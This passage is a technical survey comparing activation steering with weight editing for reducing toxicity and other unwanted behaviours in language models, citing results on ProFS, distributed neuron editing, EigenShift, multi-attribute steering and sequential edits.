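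No single measure of quality or toxicity is enough. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses a good set: two toxicity judges, perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, the perplexity of the model's own output as measured by Mistral 7B, and MMLU accuracy. A count of repeated phrases would complete the set. The second judge is worthwhile because studies with a single evaluator systematically underestimate toxicity, according to *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026).

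A developer could also subtract a constant multiple of the directions that ProFS found from the same MLP outputs. Since the directions and layers would be the same, any difference from ProFS would come from subtracting a constant amount instead of projecting.

Few studies come close to this standard, partly because researchers tend to compare similar methods with each other. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* reports that its method beats six other ways of changing activations on two models. Duan and colleagues found that GLOSS and ProFS both reduced toxicity much more than supervised fine-tuning and DPO did, with fewer examples. Neither result helps someone choose between steering and editing.

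### ProFS and Toxification Reversal on GPT-2 medium

Uppaal and colleagues made one direct comparison. They gave GPT-2 medium prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, then measured the toxicity of the outputs with Detoxify and their perplexity with GPT-2 XL. Their table also includes DExperts, which uses two additional models, an "expert" and an "anti-expert", to adjust the token probabilities at each step without changing weights or activations.

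| Method | Type of change | Toxicity | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.00% | 18.51 |
| DPO | training | 36.26% | 18.97 |
| Toxification Reversal | steering | 27.94% | 18.73 |
| ProFS | weight edit | 26.83% | 19.03 |
| DExperts | token probabilities | 13.87% | 26.43 |

ProFS and Toxification Reversal are nearly tied. ProFS has 1.1 points less toxicity, and Toxification Reversal has 0.3 points lower perplexity. The standard deviation for ProFS was 0.9 points over three runs, so the toxicity gap could easily be due to chance. A slightly weaker version of ProFS would probably have matched Toxification Reversal on both measures. The table includes only one setting for each method, so it doesn't show which would damage the text less if a developer reduced toxicity to the level of DExperts, whose output perplexity was 43% above the original.

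ProFS raised the perplexity of the model's own output by 3% but perplexity on WikiText-2 by 9%, so the first measure makes it look less damaging. Uppaal and colleagues give no WikiText-2 figure for Toxification Reversal, so its effect on ordinary prose in this model is unknown. DPO left WikiText-2 perplexity almost unchanged. The version of ProFS that edits layers 10 to 20 had nearly as little effect on it and still left less toxicity than DPO.

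The tie may not hold for larger models. In separate experiments, Toxification Reversal raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B's output almost fivefold, while ProFS raised perplexity on Llama 3.1 8B by about a fifth. The models, prompts and amount of tuning all differed, but the gap is large enough that ProFS is the safer first choice for a model of that size.

ProFS also reduced general ability only slightly. Mistral 7B's average accuracy on seven tests of comprehension and reasoning fell by about one point. Accuracy fell by three points on one of them, WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

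Uppaal and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to rate answers from Mistral 7B for harmlessness, helpfulness and detail. After ProFS edited the model using 500 examples of generally preferred and rejected answers, GPT-4o mini rated it higher than the original 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. In a separate test with answers sorted by type of harm, the edited model won 70% of comparisons on insulting behaviour. A judge that also rewards helpfulness should mark down gibberish, so these results are some evidence that ProFS did not improve its scores by breaking the text, but they do not compare ProFS with steering.

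### Why the noise test is lopsided

The same study tested the methods with corrupted inputs. Toxicity rose to 28.15% with ProFS and to 54.86% with Toxification Reversal; the second figure is higher than the unmodified model's. The two methods received different kinds of corruption, so the gap is not decisive evidence for the edit.

For ProFS, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic texts in half of the pairs. Toxification Reversal has no labelled pairs, so they swapped its toxic and polite prefixes instead. That swap reverses every steering vector, so the method pushes the model towards toxic text. A developer would notice that mistake at once, whereas a few wrong labels among hundreds are common and hard to spot.

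The closest equivalent test for ProFS would be to swap every pair. ProFS would pass that test too, because projection removes a direction regardless of which way it points. The advantage is therefore real, but it comes from projection, so a developer would also get it by projecting the same directions out of the activations.

Mean-difference steering would have been a better opponent, because it uses labelled pairs. Let $v$ be the mean difference with correct labels. If someone swaps a random fraction $f$ of the pairs, the expected steering vector becomes

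$$(1-f)\,v - f\,v = (1-2f)\,v .$$

Mean-difference steering should still work with ordinary labelling errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the vector on average keeps its direction and shrinks to 80% of its length, which the developer can correct by increasing the strength. If half the labels are wrong, only random noise is left, so the method should fail in this extreme case, where ProFS still worked.

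### Changing thousands of neurons slightly

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested a form of activation editing that reduced toxicity more than DPO on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They developed it by studying what DPO does inside a model. Lee and colleagues had suggested that DPO mainly turns down a small number of toxic neurons, where a neuron is one of the multipliers $m_i$ in an MLP block together with its down-projection column $v_i$.

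To test Lee and colleagues' explanation, Yang and colleagues took the 256 neurons whose columns pointed most strongly in the toxic direction and, in the unmodified model, set their activations to the average values they have after DPO. If the explanation were right, this should have reproduced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity. It reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

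The rest of the effect was spread across the model. DPO hardly changed the columns, which had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, but many tiny weight changes together slightly shifted the activations of all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons then contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, so the fall in toxicity was the difference between two large opposing effects.

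Yang and colleagues then copied only the helpful shifts into the unmodified model. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. Copying only the unhelpful shifts made all four models more toxic.

Their editing method applies the same idea without needing a DPO-trained model. Let $\hat w$ be a toxic direction of length one, taken from a linear classifier. A neuron adds $m_i\,(v_i^\top \hat w)$ along this direction. To reduce that amount, its activation has to go down if the column points towards toxicity and up if it points away. The method divides neurons into four groups, according to the direction of the column and the sign of the activation, and changes each activation by 1%. The four rules are equivalent to

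$$m_i' = m_i - \alpha\,|m_i|\,\operatorname{sign}(v_i^\top \hat w), \qquad \alpha = 0.01 .$$

If $S$ is the set of edited neurons in a block, the block's output along the toxic direction changes by

$$-\alpha \sum_{i\in S} |m_i|\,|v_i^\top \hat w| .$$

The change in each neuron lowers the toxic component, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. Suppose one neuron contributes 5.0 along the toxic direction and another contributes −4.9, for a total of 0.1. Lowering each contribution by 1% of its size gives 4.95 and −4.949. These small changes reduce the total to 0.001.

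A second setting, $\beta$, is the fraction of neurons to edit in each group. The table shows the results with $\beta = 0.6$ on the challenge prompts. Each cell gives, in order, the Detoxify score, perplexity on WikiText-2, and an F1 score (higher is better) for how well the model's tokens match the real text of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences. Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, which is converted here to ordinary perplexity.

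| Model | No change | Probe steering | DPO | Distributed editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 / 21.8 / 0.193 | 0.310 / 24.3 / 0.191 | 0.210 / 23.3 / 0.195 | 0.159 / 21.8 / 0.181 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 / 7.0 / 0.225 | 0.335 / 15.2 / 0.187 | 0.241 / 14.7 / 0.221 | 0.183 / 8.2 / 0.193 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 / 100 / 0.231 | 0.260 / 250 / 0.228 | 0.245 / 172 / 0.228 | 0.200 / 96 / 0.201 |
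| Mistral 7B | 0.507 / 5.8 / 0.221 | 0.350 / 9.3 / 0.220 | 0.191 / 7.5 / 0.223 | 0.098 / 5.9 / 0.196 |

Distributed editing had the lowest toxicity on all four models and the lowest perplexity of the three methods. But it reduced F1 by 6% to 14%, while DPO kept F1 almost constant. With $\beta = 0.55$ on Llama, distributed editing and DPO had the same toxicity, 0.241. Editing had better perplexity (7.1 against 14.7) but worse F1 (0.196 against 0.221), so which method did less damage to the text depends on the measure.

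Neither measure uses the text that the model writes after a provocative prompt. With $\beta = 0.8$, Mistral's toxicity fell from 0.507 to 0.038 and its WikiText-2 perplexity barely changed. That would be a remarkable success if the outputs were still sensible, which a developer should check by counting repetitions and reading a sample. Gemma's starting perplexity of 100 is implausibly high for a model of its size, perhaps because of how the experiment formatted its input, so I would give little weight to its perplexity scores.

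Distributed editing can work with very little data. In one version, Yang and colleagues replaced the classifier with the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks". With $\beta = 0.6$, this version reduced toxicity more than DPO on Gemma and Mistral but less on GPT-2 and Llama. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 on Llama cut toxicity to 0.116, but perplexity reached about 337, so this is probably a case of pseudo-detoxification.

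The method depends on toxicity having one main direction. Yang and colleagues tried three toxic directions in GPT-2 medium, for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the columns they examined pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. For those columns, the rule doesn't determine whether to raise or lower the activation.

### Better steering, or just a different change?

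Plain probe steering performed worse than DPO on all four models. This fairly crude form of steering subtracts the classifier's direction from the residual stream in the last layer only. Yang and colleagues also tested one higher steering strength for each model. On GPT-2 medium, this reduced toxicity to 0.250 at a perplexity of 28.2, still worse than DPO on both measures. On Llama, it brought toxicity to 0.267 but raised perplexity to about 34.

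So a trained weight change beat one way of changing activations and, on toxicity and perplexity, lost to another. The design of the change seems to matter more than where it is stored. Distributed editing might not even have to run at inference. If each neuron stays in the group that its average activation puts it in, its multiplier is always 0.99 or 1.01, and

$$(0.99\,m_i)\,v_i = m_i\,(0.99\,v_i).$$

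A developer could therefore rescale the columns once and store the result. This doesn't work if the group depends on the sign of each token's activation, because the same column would need different multipliers for different tokens.

The study also gives reason to doubt the comparison between ProFS and DPO. Yang and colleagues trained DPO on 24,576 pairs and reduced GPT-2 medium's toxicity by 61%. Uppaal and colleagues trained it on 2,000 pairs and got a 24% reduction, compared with 44% for ProFS. Other training settings also differed, but DPO probably needed the additional data. ProFS looks like the better choice when only a few hundred pairs are available, but it may not be with tens of thousands.

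### Output-layer edits and dampened neurons

In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) compared two methods on five models, one that edits weights and one that changes activations. The weight edit, EigenShift, changes only the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final activation $h$ into token scores. They argue that suppressing neurons throughout a model also damages its ability to recognise toxic text, and that this ability helps it write normally.

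EigenShift uses singular value decomposition to write the token scores as

$$W_U h = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i\,(v_i^\top h).$$

Each direction $v_i$ picks out one component of the activation, $\sigma_i$ sets its strength and $u_i$ converts it into scores for all the tokens. The method finds the directions whose average component is much larger just before toxic tokens than just before non-toxic ones. It then multiplies their $\sigma_i$ by a factor $\alpha$ below 1.

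This edit has an exact steering equivalent. If $T$ is the set of chosen directions, the edited matrix gives the same scores as applying the original matrix to

$$h' = h - (1-\alpha)\sum_{i\in T} v_i v_i^\top h .$$

EigenShift partly projects toxic directions out of the final activation. AurA scales each neuron that detects toxicity by a fixed multiplier, which is smaller for neurons that detect it more accurately. This multiplier can also be built into the weights, so either method could run as an edit or as steering. The experiment therefore compares changes made in different places in the model.

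Each cell gives toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, then perplexity on Wikipedia.

| Model | No change | AurA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.13% / 6.2 | 3.59% / 19.3 | 4.71% / 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.89% / 6.3 | 6.75% / 8.3 | 4.65% / 9.9 |
| MPT 7B | 11.13% / 6.8 | 2.83% / 7.7 | 2.33% / 6.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.74% / 9.0 | 2.91% / 10.3 | 3.24% / 9.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80% / 22.1 | 8.10% / 20.6 | 8.01% / 22.0 |

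MPT was the only model on which EigenShift both lowered toxicity more and did less damage to the text. On Llama and Falcon, it did less damage but left more toxicity, and on Mistral it did more damage but left less toxicity. Neither method did much for GPT-2 XL. Shaik and colleagues nevertheless rank EigenShift first on four of the five models, using a score that combines the reduction in toxicity with the change in perplexity. In this score, doubling the perplexity halves the quality term. That weighting is arbitrary, and a developer with different priorities could reasonably reverse some of the rankings. Running both methods at several strengths would have been more informative.

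In the same experiment, setting the toxicity-detecting neurons in Llama 2 to zero reduced toxicity to 0% but raised perplexity from 6 to more than 43,000. The sample output is a string of word fragments.

### Early layers or late ones

These methods also change different parts of the model. EigenShift changes the very end of the model, and ProFS changes the upper layers. Beniwal and Singh found that toxicity is disproportionately encoded in early MLP layers, although the pattern varied between architectures. They compared activations on toxic and neutral prompts to find the responsible layers and neurons, then suppressed them by either scaling activations at inference or making rank-one weight edits. Across five models, two benchmarks and 90 configurations, they report consistent reductions in toxicity with little loss of language quality. That overall result doesn't show whether scaling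 or rank-one edits work better.

*On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* also found toxic content in the early MLP layers, this time in GPT-2 XL. Editing those layers reduced toxic output on innocent-looking adversarial prompts from 62.86% to 28.61%. Perplexity rose 36%, from 78.18 to 106.06.

This conflicts with Uppaal and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 medium, in which editing the early layers made the model more toxic. One possible explanation is that early layers hold information about toxic words that a precise edit can change, while projecting whole directions out of those layers disrupts too much else. Yang and colleagues found that DPO's effect on the toxic direction grew towards the later layers, but they caution that this may partly reflect their classifier, which they trained on the last layer. Because these results disagree, a developer using either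 kind of method should test several ranges of layers.

### Refusal, truthfulness and shorter reasoning

Better-controlled comparisons exist for behaviours other than toxicity. Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods. Representation engineering adds a separate vector to the output of every attention and MLP block. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds one vector at a single layer, a third of the way through the model. ODESteer acts at the same layer as CAA but adapts the change to the activation.

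For refusal, they gave Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct harmful requests that contained jailbreak text and counted how often the models refused. For truthfulness, they measured how often Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B assigned a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one. For reasoning, they counted the tokens that two reasoning models wrote before answering. They also tested each model's general ability with questions on mathematics, programming and other subjects.

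At equal general ability, Steer2Edit outperformed the strongest steering method by an average of 17.2% on refusal, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. Representation engineering is the most informative comparison because it also uses one vector per block. The result suggests that editing each attention head and neuron separately does less damage than shifting the whole block's output by a constant.

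CAA matched Steer2Edit on refusal in Mistral, so a single vector at one layer can sometimes be enough. But CAA and ODESteer had almost no effect on reasoning length. Steer2Edit mostly changed a few attention heads for refusal and truthfulness, while for reasoning it changed MLP neurons across many layers, which suggests that a method acting at one layer has little chance of controlling reasoning length.

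Toxicity could depend mainly on MLPs or on attention heads. The DPO experiments suggest that it involves thousands of MLP neurons, which would put single-layer steering at a disadvantage. But DESTEIN reduced toxicity much more, and with less damage to the text, when it steered attention heads instead of MLP blocks. Someone using Steer2Edit to reduce toxicity should therefore let it edit both attention heads and MLPs.

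Sun and colleagues searched over three settings for Steer2Edit but applied CAA and ODESteer at one fixed layer. This gave Steer2Edit some advantage, because the best layer for steering often varies between models. The general tests measure whether answers are correct, so they could miss repetition or awkward prose.

### Sycophancy and weight arithmetic

Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, tested a weight edit on sycophancy. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. If $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the resulting weights, the edit to the original weights $W$ is

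$$W' = W + k\,(W_+ - W_-),$$

where $k$ sets the strength and its sign determines whether the behaviour increases or decreases. This is the weight-space version of a mean-difference steering vector. Subtracting one copy from the other cancels changes that both learned, such as the format of the training answers.

Before general ability declined, the weight edit often carried over to new kinds of prompts better than activation steering did. This is encouraging for detoxification, where the examples rarely cover everything users will write. However, the weight edit needs two training runs, while a steering vector needs only forward passes. The sycophancy result also does not measure insults or obscenity.

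### Instructed sexism and falsehood

The edit by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues needs no training, and their test comes closer to measuring toxic text. They asked five instruction-tuned models questions about gender and told the models to give sexist answers. They compared the edit mainly with activation steering.

The method starts with 25 questions, each paired with an instruction to answer in a sexist way and another to answer fairly. Each column $j$ of a weight matrix multiplies one number in the matrix's input. The method measures how large that number typically is under the sexist instructions, $n_j^F$, and under the fair ones, $n_j^T$. Apart from a constant factor, the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ then gets the score

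$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\left(n_j^F - \frac{n_j^T}{r}\right).$$

A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is much more active when the model is prompted to be sexist. The setting $r$ controls how much more active the input must be. With $r = 0.5$, for example, it must be more than twice as large. The method multiplies the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each attention and MLP matrix by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is negative. A value of −0.5 halves the weights, −1 sets them to zero, and anything lower reverses their sign.

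Another language model classified each answer as sexist, fair, broken or a refusal, so broken text did not count as fair. The table shows what share of the answers to 116 new questions were sexist.

| Model | No change | Steering | Fairness prompt | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 75.9% | 37.9% | 32.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.5% | 14.7% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Falcon3 3B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 23.3% | 21.6% |
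| OLMo 2 1B | 72.4% | 68.1% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.2% | 59.5% | 23.3% | 15.5% |
| Average | 57.9% | 50.9% | 30.2% | 24.3% |

The weight edit clearly beat steering on every model. Its lead over a system prompt asking for fair answers was much smaller, and was just one answer on Phi-4-mini. The prompt is also far easier to add, so it makes sense for developers to try it first.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also compared the methods at many strengths. Among settings that raised perplexity by no more than 15%, 82.5% of Llama's answers to the validation questions were non-sexist with the best edit, compared with 12.5% with the best steering. Both methods had the same perplexity limit, so the edit's advantage did not come simply from applying it more strongly.

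The chosen edits still raised perplexity by 4% to 14% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Llama and Qwen also became worse at following harmless instructions about style.

The edit may do better partly because its effect depends on the input. It changes the matrix's output very little when the selected inputs are small, whereas the steering vector adds the same amount every time. Gated steering would therefore have been a stronger baseline.

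The same method also made models lie less often when told to. Across five models, the edited versions answered honestly 84.9% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 78.7% for steering and 63.0% for the unedited models. On another, the figures were 79.4%, 74.8% and 54.5%. The lead over steering is much smaller than it was for sexism, so the size of the advantage depends on the behaviour. The edit also made four of the models 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, usually because they corrected the facts instead.

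A further experiment used prompts in a different format from those used to build the edits and the steering. On single questions, edited models were honest 95.8% of the time and steered models 83.4%. In conversations of several turns, edited models averaged 73.6% and steered models 69.5%, and two of the four edited models were less honest than before editing. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues point out that they edited many layers but steered only one, so the test does not show that changing weights is better than changing activations. When they steered several layers at once on the two honesty benchmarks, steering still scored four to five points below the edit.

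## Combining detoxification with other behaviour changes

A developer who wants less toxic text often wants other changes too, such as more truthful or shorter answers. The second change can weaken the first, make it too strong, or damage text that neither change would damage alone. These effects are largely geometric, so two-dimensional vectors are enough to show them.

### What happens when directions overlap

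Let $t$ be a toxic direction and $u$ the direction of a second behaviour, both of length one:

$$t = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad u = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine similarity of $t$ and $u$ is 0.6, so the two directions partly overlap. Suppose additive steering subtracts $5t$ to reduce toxicity and adds $5u$ to make the model more truthful. The total shift is $-5t + 5u = (-2, 4)$. The component along $t$ falls by 2 instead of 5, and the component along $u$ rises by 2 instead of 5, so each change cancels 60% of the other. If the developer instead subtracted both $5t$ and $5u$ to reduce both behaviours, both components would fall by 8, which might be enough to make the text incoherent. If the directions were perpendicular, each component would change by exactly 5. The order of the shifts does not matter at a single layer, because their sum is the same.

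Order does matter for projection. Take an activation $h = (5, 5)$ and remove the two directions one after the other.

| Order | After the first projection | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| $t$, then $u$ | (0, 5) | (−2.4, 1.8) |
| $u$, then $t$ | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

In the first row, removing $u$ brings back a component of −2.4 along the toxic direction $t$. In the second row, nothing remains along $t$, but a component of −0.48 remains along $u$. The last projection removes its own direction completely but partly undoes the earlier projection. The same happens with weight edits, because $(I-uu^\top)(I-tt^\top)W$ and $(I-tt^\top)(I-uu^\top)W$ are different matrices unless the directions are perpendicular or parallel.

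To avoid this, the developer can remove the whole plane that contains both directions. The part of $u$ perpendicular to $t$, rescaled to length one, is $(0, 1)$. With $t$ and this vector as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the projection is

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h .$$

The result has no component along either direction, and it is the same whichever direction the developer starts with. In two dimensions this leaves nothing, but in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions it leaves 4,094 unchanged. If $t$ and $u$ are almost parallel, though, the second column of $Q$ comes from the small difference between them, which may be mostly noise.

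### Several steering vectors in one model

Overlaps of this size occur in practice. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found a cosine similarity of 0.87 between the directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems in Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared ordinary additive steering with setting each component to a target value. For several behaviours at once, they write the activation as

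$$x = r + z_1u_1 + z_2u_2 + \dots + z_ku_k ,$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to all the steering directions $u_i$, and then set the numbers $z_i$ together. They prove that the order of setting them makes no difference.

They measured interference by varying the strength of one behaviour and recording how much the score for another, the model's preference between two given answers, changed. Over the strongly overlapping pairs, the score's standard deviation averaged 1.51 with additive steering and 0.83 with the joint method. When they set the components one after the other, it was 0.36 for the behaviour set last and 0.98 for the one set first, as the projection example would suggest.

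Although the joint method gives independent coefficients, setting the toxic one to zero may not remove the toxic direction from the activation. For example, the activation $(5, 5)$ equals $1.25t + 6.25u$. Setting the toxic coefficient to zero leaves $6.25u = (3.75, 5)$, which still has a component of 3.75 along $t$. Setting both coefficients to zero removes this component and is the same as removing the plane.

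Ogasawara and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on toxicity, truthfulness and bias. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the non-toxic, true or unbiased answer.

| Method | Toxicity | Truthfulness | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 89.0 | 63.0 | 59.5 |
| Additive | 81.0 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Setting each component separately | 96.0 | 84.0 | 72.0 |
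| Setting them jointly | 95.0 | 78.5 | 69.5 |

Additive steering left the model worse on toxicity and truthfulness than no steering. Most of the improvement came from setting components instead of adding to them. The joint version was slightly worse than the simpler one, so these three directions probably don't overlap much. In the test, the model only chooses between two answers, so the result doesn't show that it would write fewer insults.

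Developers can also train the vectors to interfere less with each other. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, gave each behaviour its own input-dependent gate and penalised the squared cosine similarity between every pair of vectors. They compared this method, MAT-Steer, with several others on Llama 3.1 8B, again using multiple-choice questions. Two of the other methods use LoRA adapters, which are low-rank weight changes trained while the original weights stay fixed.

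| Method | Toxicity | Truthfulness | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 48.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| ITI (additive steering) | 52.6 | 52.7 | 53.5 |
| One adapter per behaviour, merged | 54.7 | 53.3 | 55.4 |
| DPO adapter | 55.9 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| MAT-Steer | 57.6 | 61.9 | 60.3 |

Merging separately trained weight changes worked a little better than plain steering, and the gated vectors did best. The penalty on overlap between vectors explains only a small part of the gated vectors' advantage, since truthfulness was still 59.7% without it. The two studies' starting scores on toxicity differ widely (48% and 89%), perhaps because Ogasawara and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model and prepared the questions differently, so results are best compared only within each study.

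Many developers will want brevity alongside detoxification. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a brevity vector with vectors for the output language and for complying with harmful requests, in four models of 8 to 70 billion weights. Simply adding the vectors could steer two behaviours at once if each vector acted at its own best layer. The language and brevity vectors combined less reliably at later layers, where they overlapped more. Successful combinations can still contain errors, such as the ungrammatical "Kein Infektion" in a short German answer about vaccination.

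They did not test toxicity, and shorter answers would complicate such a test because they leave less room for insults. The toxicity score can fall just because the model wrote less. A developer should compare outputs of equal length before attributing a lower score to the detoxification vector.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), every behaviour became weaker as the number of combined steering vectors grew. With four vectors, most methods had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. Scaling each vector to length one kept the text more coherent.

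### Ten edits in a row

A developer can combine several projection edits with a one-line formula, but edits made by training have no such formula, and each new one can disturb what the last one achieved. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* tested whether such edits accumulate using DINM, which tunes one layer so that the model gives a safe answer to one harmful request. The study drew ten unsafe cases at random from SafeEdit and edited each model on them in sequence, applying each edit to the already edited model. After each edit, it ran all ten cases and counted unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. If edits accumulate well, the number of failures should fall with every step.

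| Model | As edits accumulated |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2-7B | improved at first, worse after more than eight cases |
| Ministral 8B | little repetition, but more unsafe answers |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B | severe repetition |

Ministral is the clearest case of interference, because its text stayed intact while edits for some cases seem to have undone edits for others. The repetition in the other three models may partly come from too much training, because the study chose its learning rates and step counts for single edits, and ten edits meant ten times as much training. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 2 kept improving with 14 steps per edit, while Mistral broke down with only two.

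The sample is so small that each answer is worth ten percentage points, and the study tried only one random order out of more than three million. It argues that a robust method shouldn't depend on a lucky order, so one failure is enough to show a weakness. That is fair for the five models that failed, but Llama 2 might have failed in another order. The cases are all harmful requests, so the experiment shows only what happens when a developer applies similar safety edits one after another. Nobody has run the same test with a toxicity edit followed by one for truthfulness or brevity.

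### Turning merged weight changes into steering vectors

Weight changes have a better record than steering vectors when developers simply add them together. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from this difference and try to turn good weight changes into good vectors. They train one LoRA adapter for each behaviour, giving a weight change $\Delta W_k$, and merge the adapters with adjustable strengths $s_k$:

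$$W(s) = W + s_1\Delta W_1 + \dots + s_n\Delta W_n .$$

This is close to the weight arithmetic that Fierro and Roger applied to sycophancy. Let $h(x, s)$ be the activation that the merged model computes at some layer for input $x$. For small strengths, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$h(x,s) \approx h(x,0) + \sum_k s_k\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_k}(x,0).$$

Each derivative is the direction in which the activation starts to move as the developer turns up one adapter. It varies with the input, so Kunda and colleagues average it over $M$ prompts to get a fixed steering vector:

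$$v_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_k}(x_m, 0).$$

The steered model then adds $\sum_k s_kv_k$ at that layer, as in any additive method.

The approximation leaves out part of the interaction between behaviours. Suppose two adapters with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ act one after the other, multiplying a quantity by $1+s_1$ and then by $1+s_2$. The merged model computes $1 + s_1 + s_2 + s_1s_2$, while the steered model computes $1 + s_1 + s_2$. The results are 1.21 and 1.20 when both strengths are 0.1, but 4 and 3 when both are 1. The error from this step is at most half the squared length of the strength vector $s$ times a bound on the second derivatives. Kunda and colleagues therefore also propose a merging method, HeRD-Merging, which adds a small trained correction for each combination of behaviours and sizes the corrections to keep those derivatives low.

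The experiment covered three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, pompous language. Each model ran with every combination of the three, and classifiers checked whether each requested style appeared. The table gives the average success rate, and its last three rows use HeRD-Merging.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best other steering method | 25.4 | 39.2 | 31.3 |
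| First-order steering, one layer | 64.7 | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| First-order steering, all layers | 81.2 | 35.4 | 34.3 |
| Merged weights | 92.4 | 78.9 | 68.5 |

Averaged over the models, first-order steering at one layer succeeded 46.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best other steering method and 79.9% for the merged weights. Nearly all of its lead over the other steering method comes from Qwen, and on Gemma the lead is under one point. Steering at every layer brought Qwen close to the merged model but made Mistral worse, so the number of layers changed doesn't fully explain the gap between steering and merged weights.

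A developer who already has the adapters would get better results by merging them. The vectors make sense if the weights must stay unchanged. It is unclear how far these results apply to toxicity, because bullet points are easy to add and detect, whereas detoxification has to suppress something that appears only occasionally. A style classifier also may not detect damaged text.

### Side effects on behaviours nobody meant to change

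Even a single change can alter other behaviours, so a combination may go wrong before the developer has added the second part. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such side effects with 17 datasets covering harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods, towards harmful compliance or away from hallucination or bias. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

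$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $N$ datasets outside the area they were steering. Squaring the differences means that accidental improvements count as much as harm.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. The largest changes were in moral or political judgement and in social behaviour, such as flattering the user. Some effects went in opposite directions in different models. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

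The test most closely related to toxicity measures whether the model agrees with toxic statements about demographic groups from ToxiGen. Steering towards harmful compliance made Llama much worse on this test but had almost no effect on Qwen. A model can therefore become more likely to help with crimes without becoming more likely to endorse abuse, which is another reason to treat the two kinds of detoxification separately.

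Siu and colleagues also tested two ways of limiting side effects, a filter and a gate. The filter, which they used by default, rejected any steering setting that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Without it, entanglement often more than doubled. When they used a gate instead, steering towards harmful compliance was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its side effects were close to those of filtered steering. Gating also helped against hallucination on average.

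The gate failed in two cases that matter for detoxification. It did badly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions that Siu and colleagues had used to set its threshold, so it opened too often. When they steered Llama against answers that contradict the prompt's text, the gated model became partly jailbroken and far more biased on the ToxiGen test. A developer who added such a change to improve accuracy could undo much of an earlier detoxification.

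These results are also relevant to weight edits, because one of the five methods projects a direction out of the residual stream at every layer. In Llama and Qwen, folding this projection into the weights would have exactly the same side effects as applying it at inference time.

### Subtracting only the toxic part of a weight change

Developers can also reduce toxicity by fine-tuning a model on toxic text and subtracting the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model. But the model also learns ordinary things from that text, such as grammar and the format of the examples, and subtracting the whole vector removes those too. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) therefore first remove whatever the toxicity vector shares with task vectors for unrelated subjects, then subtract the rest.

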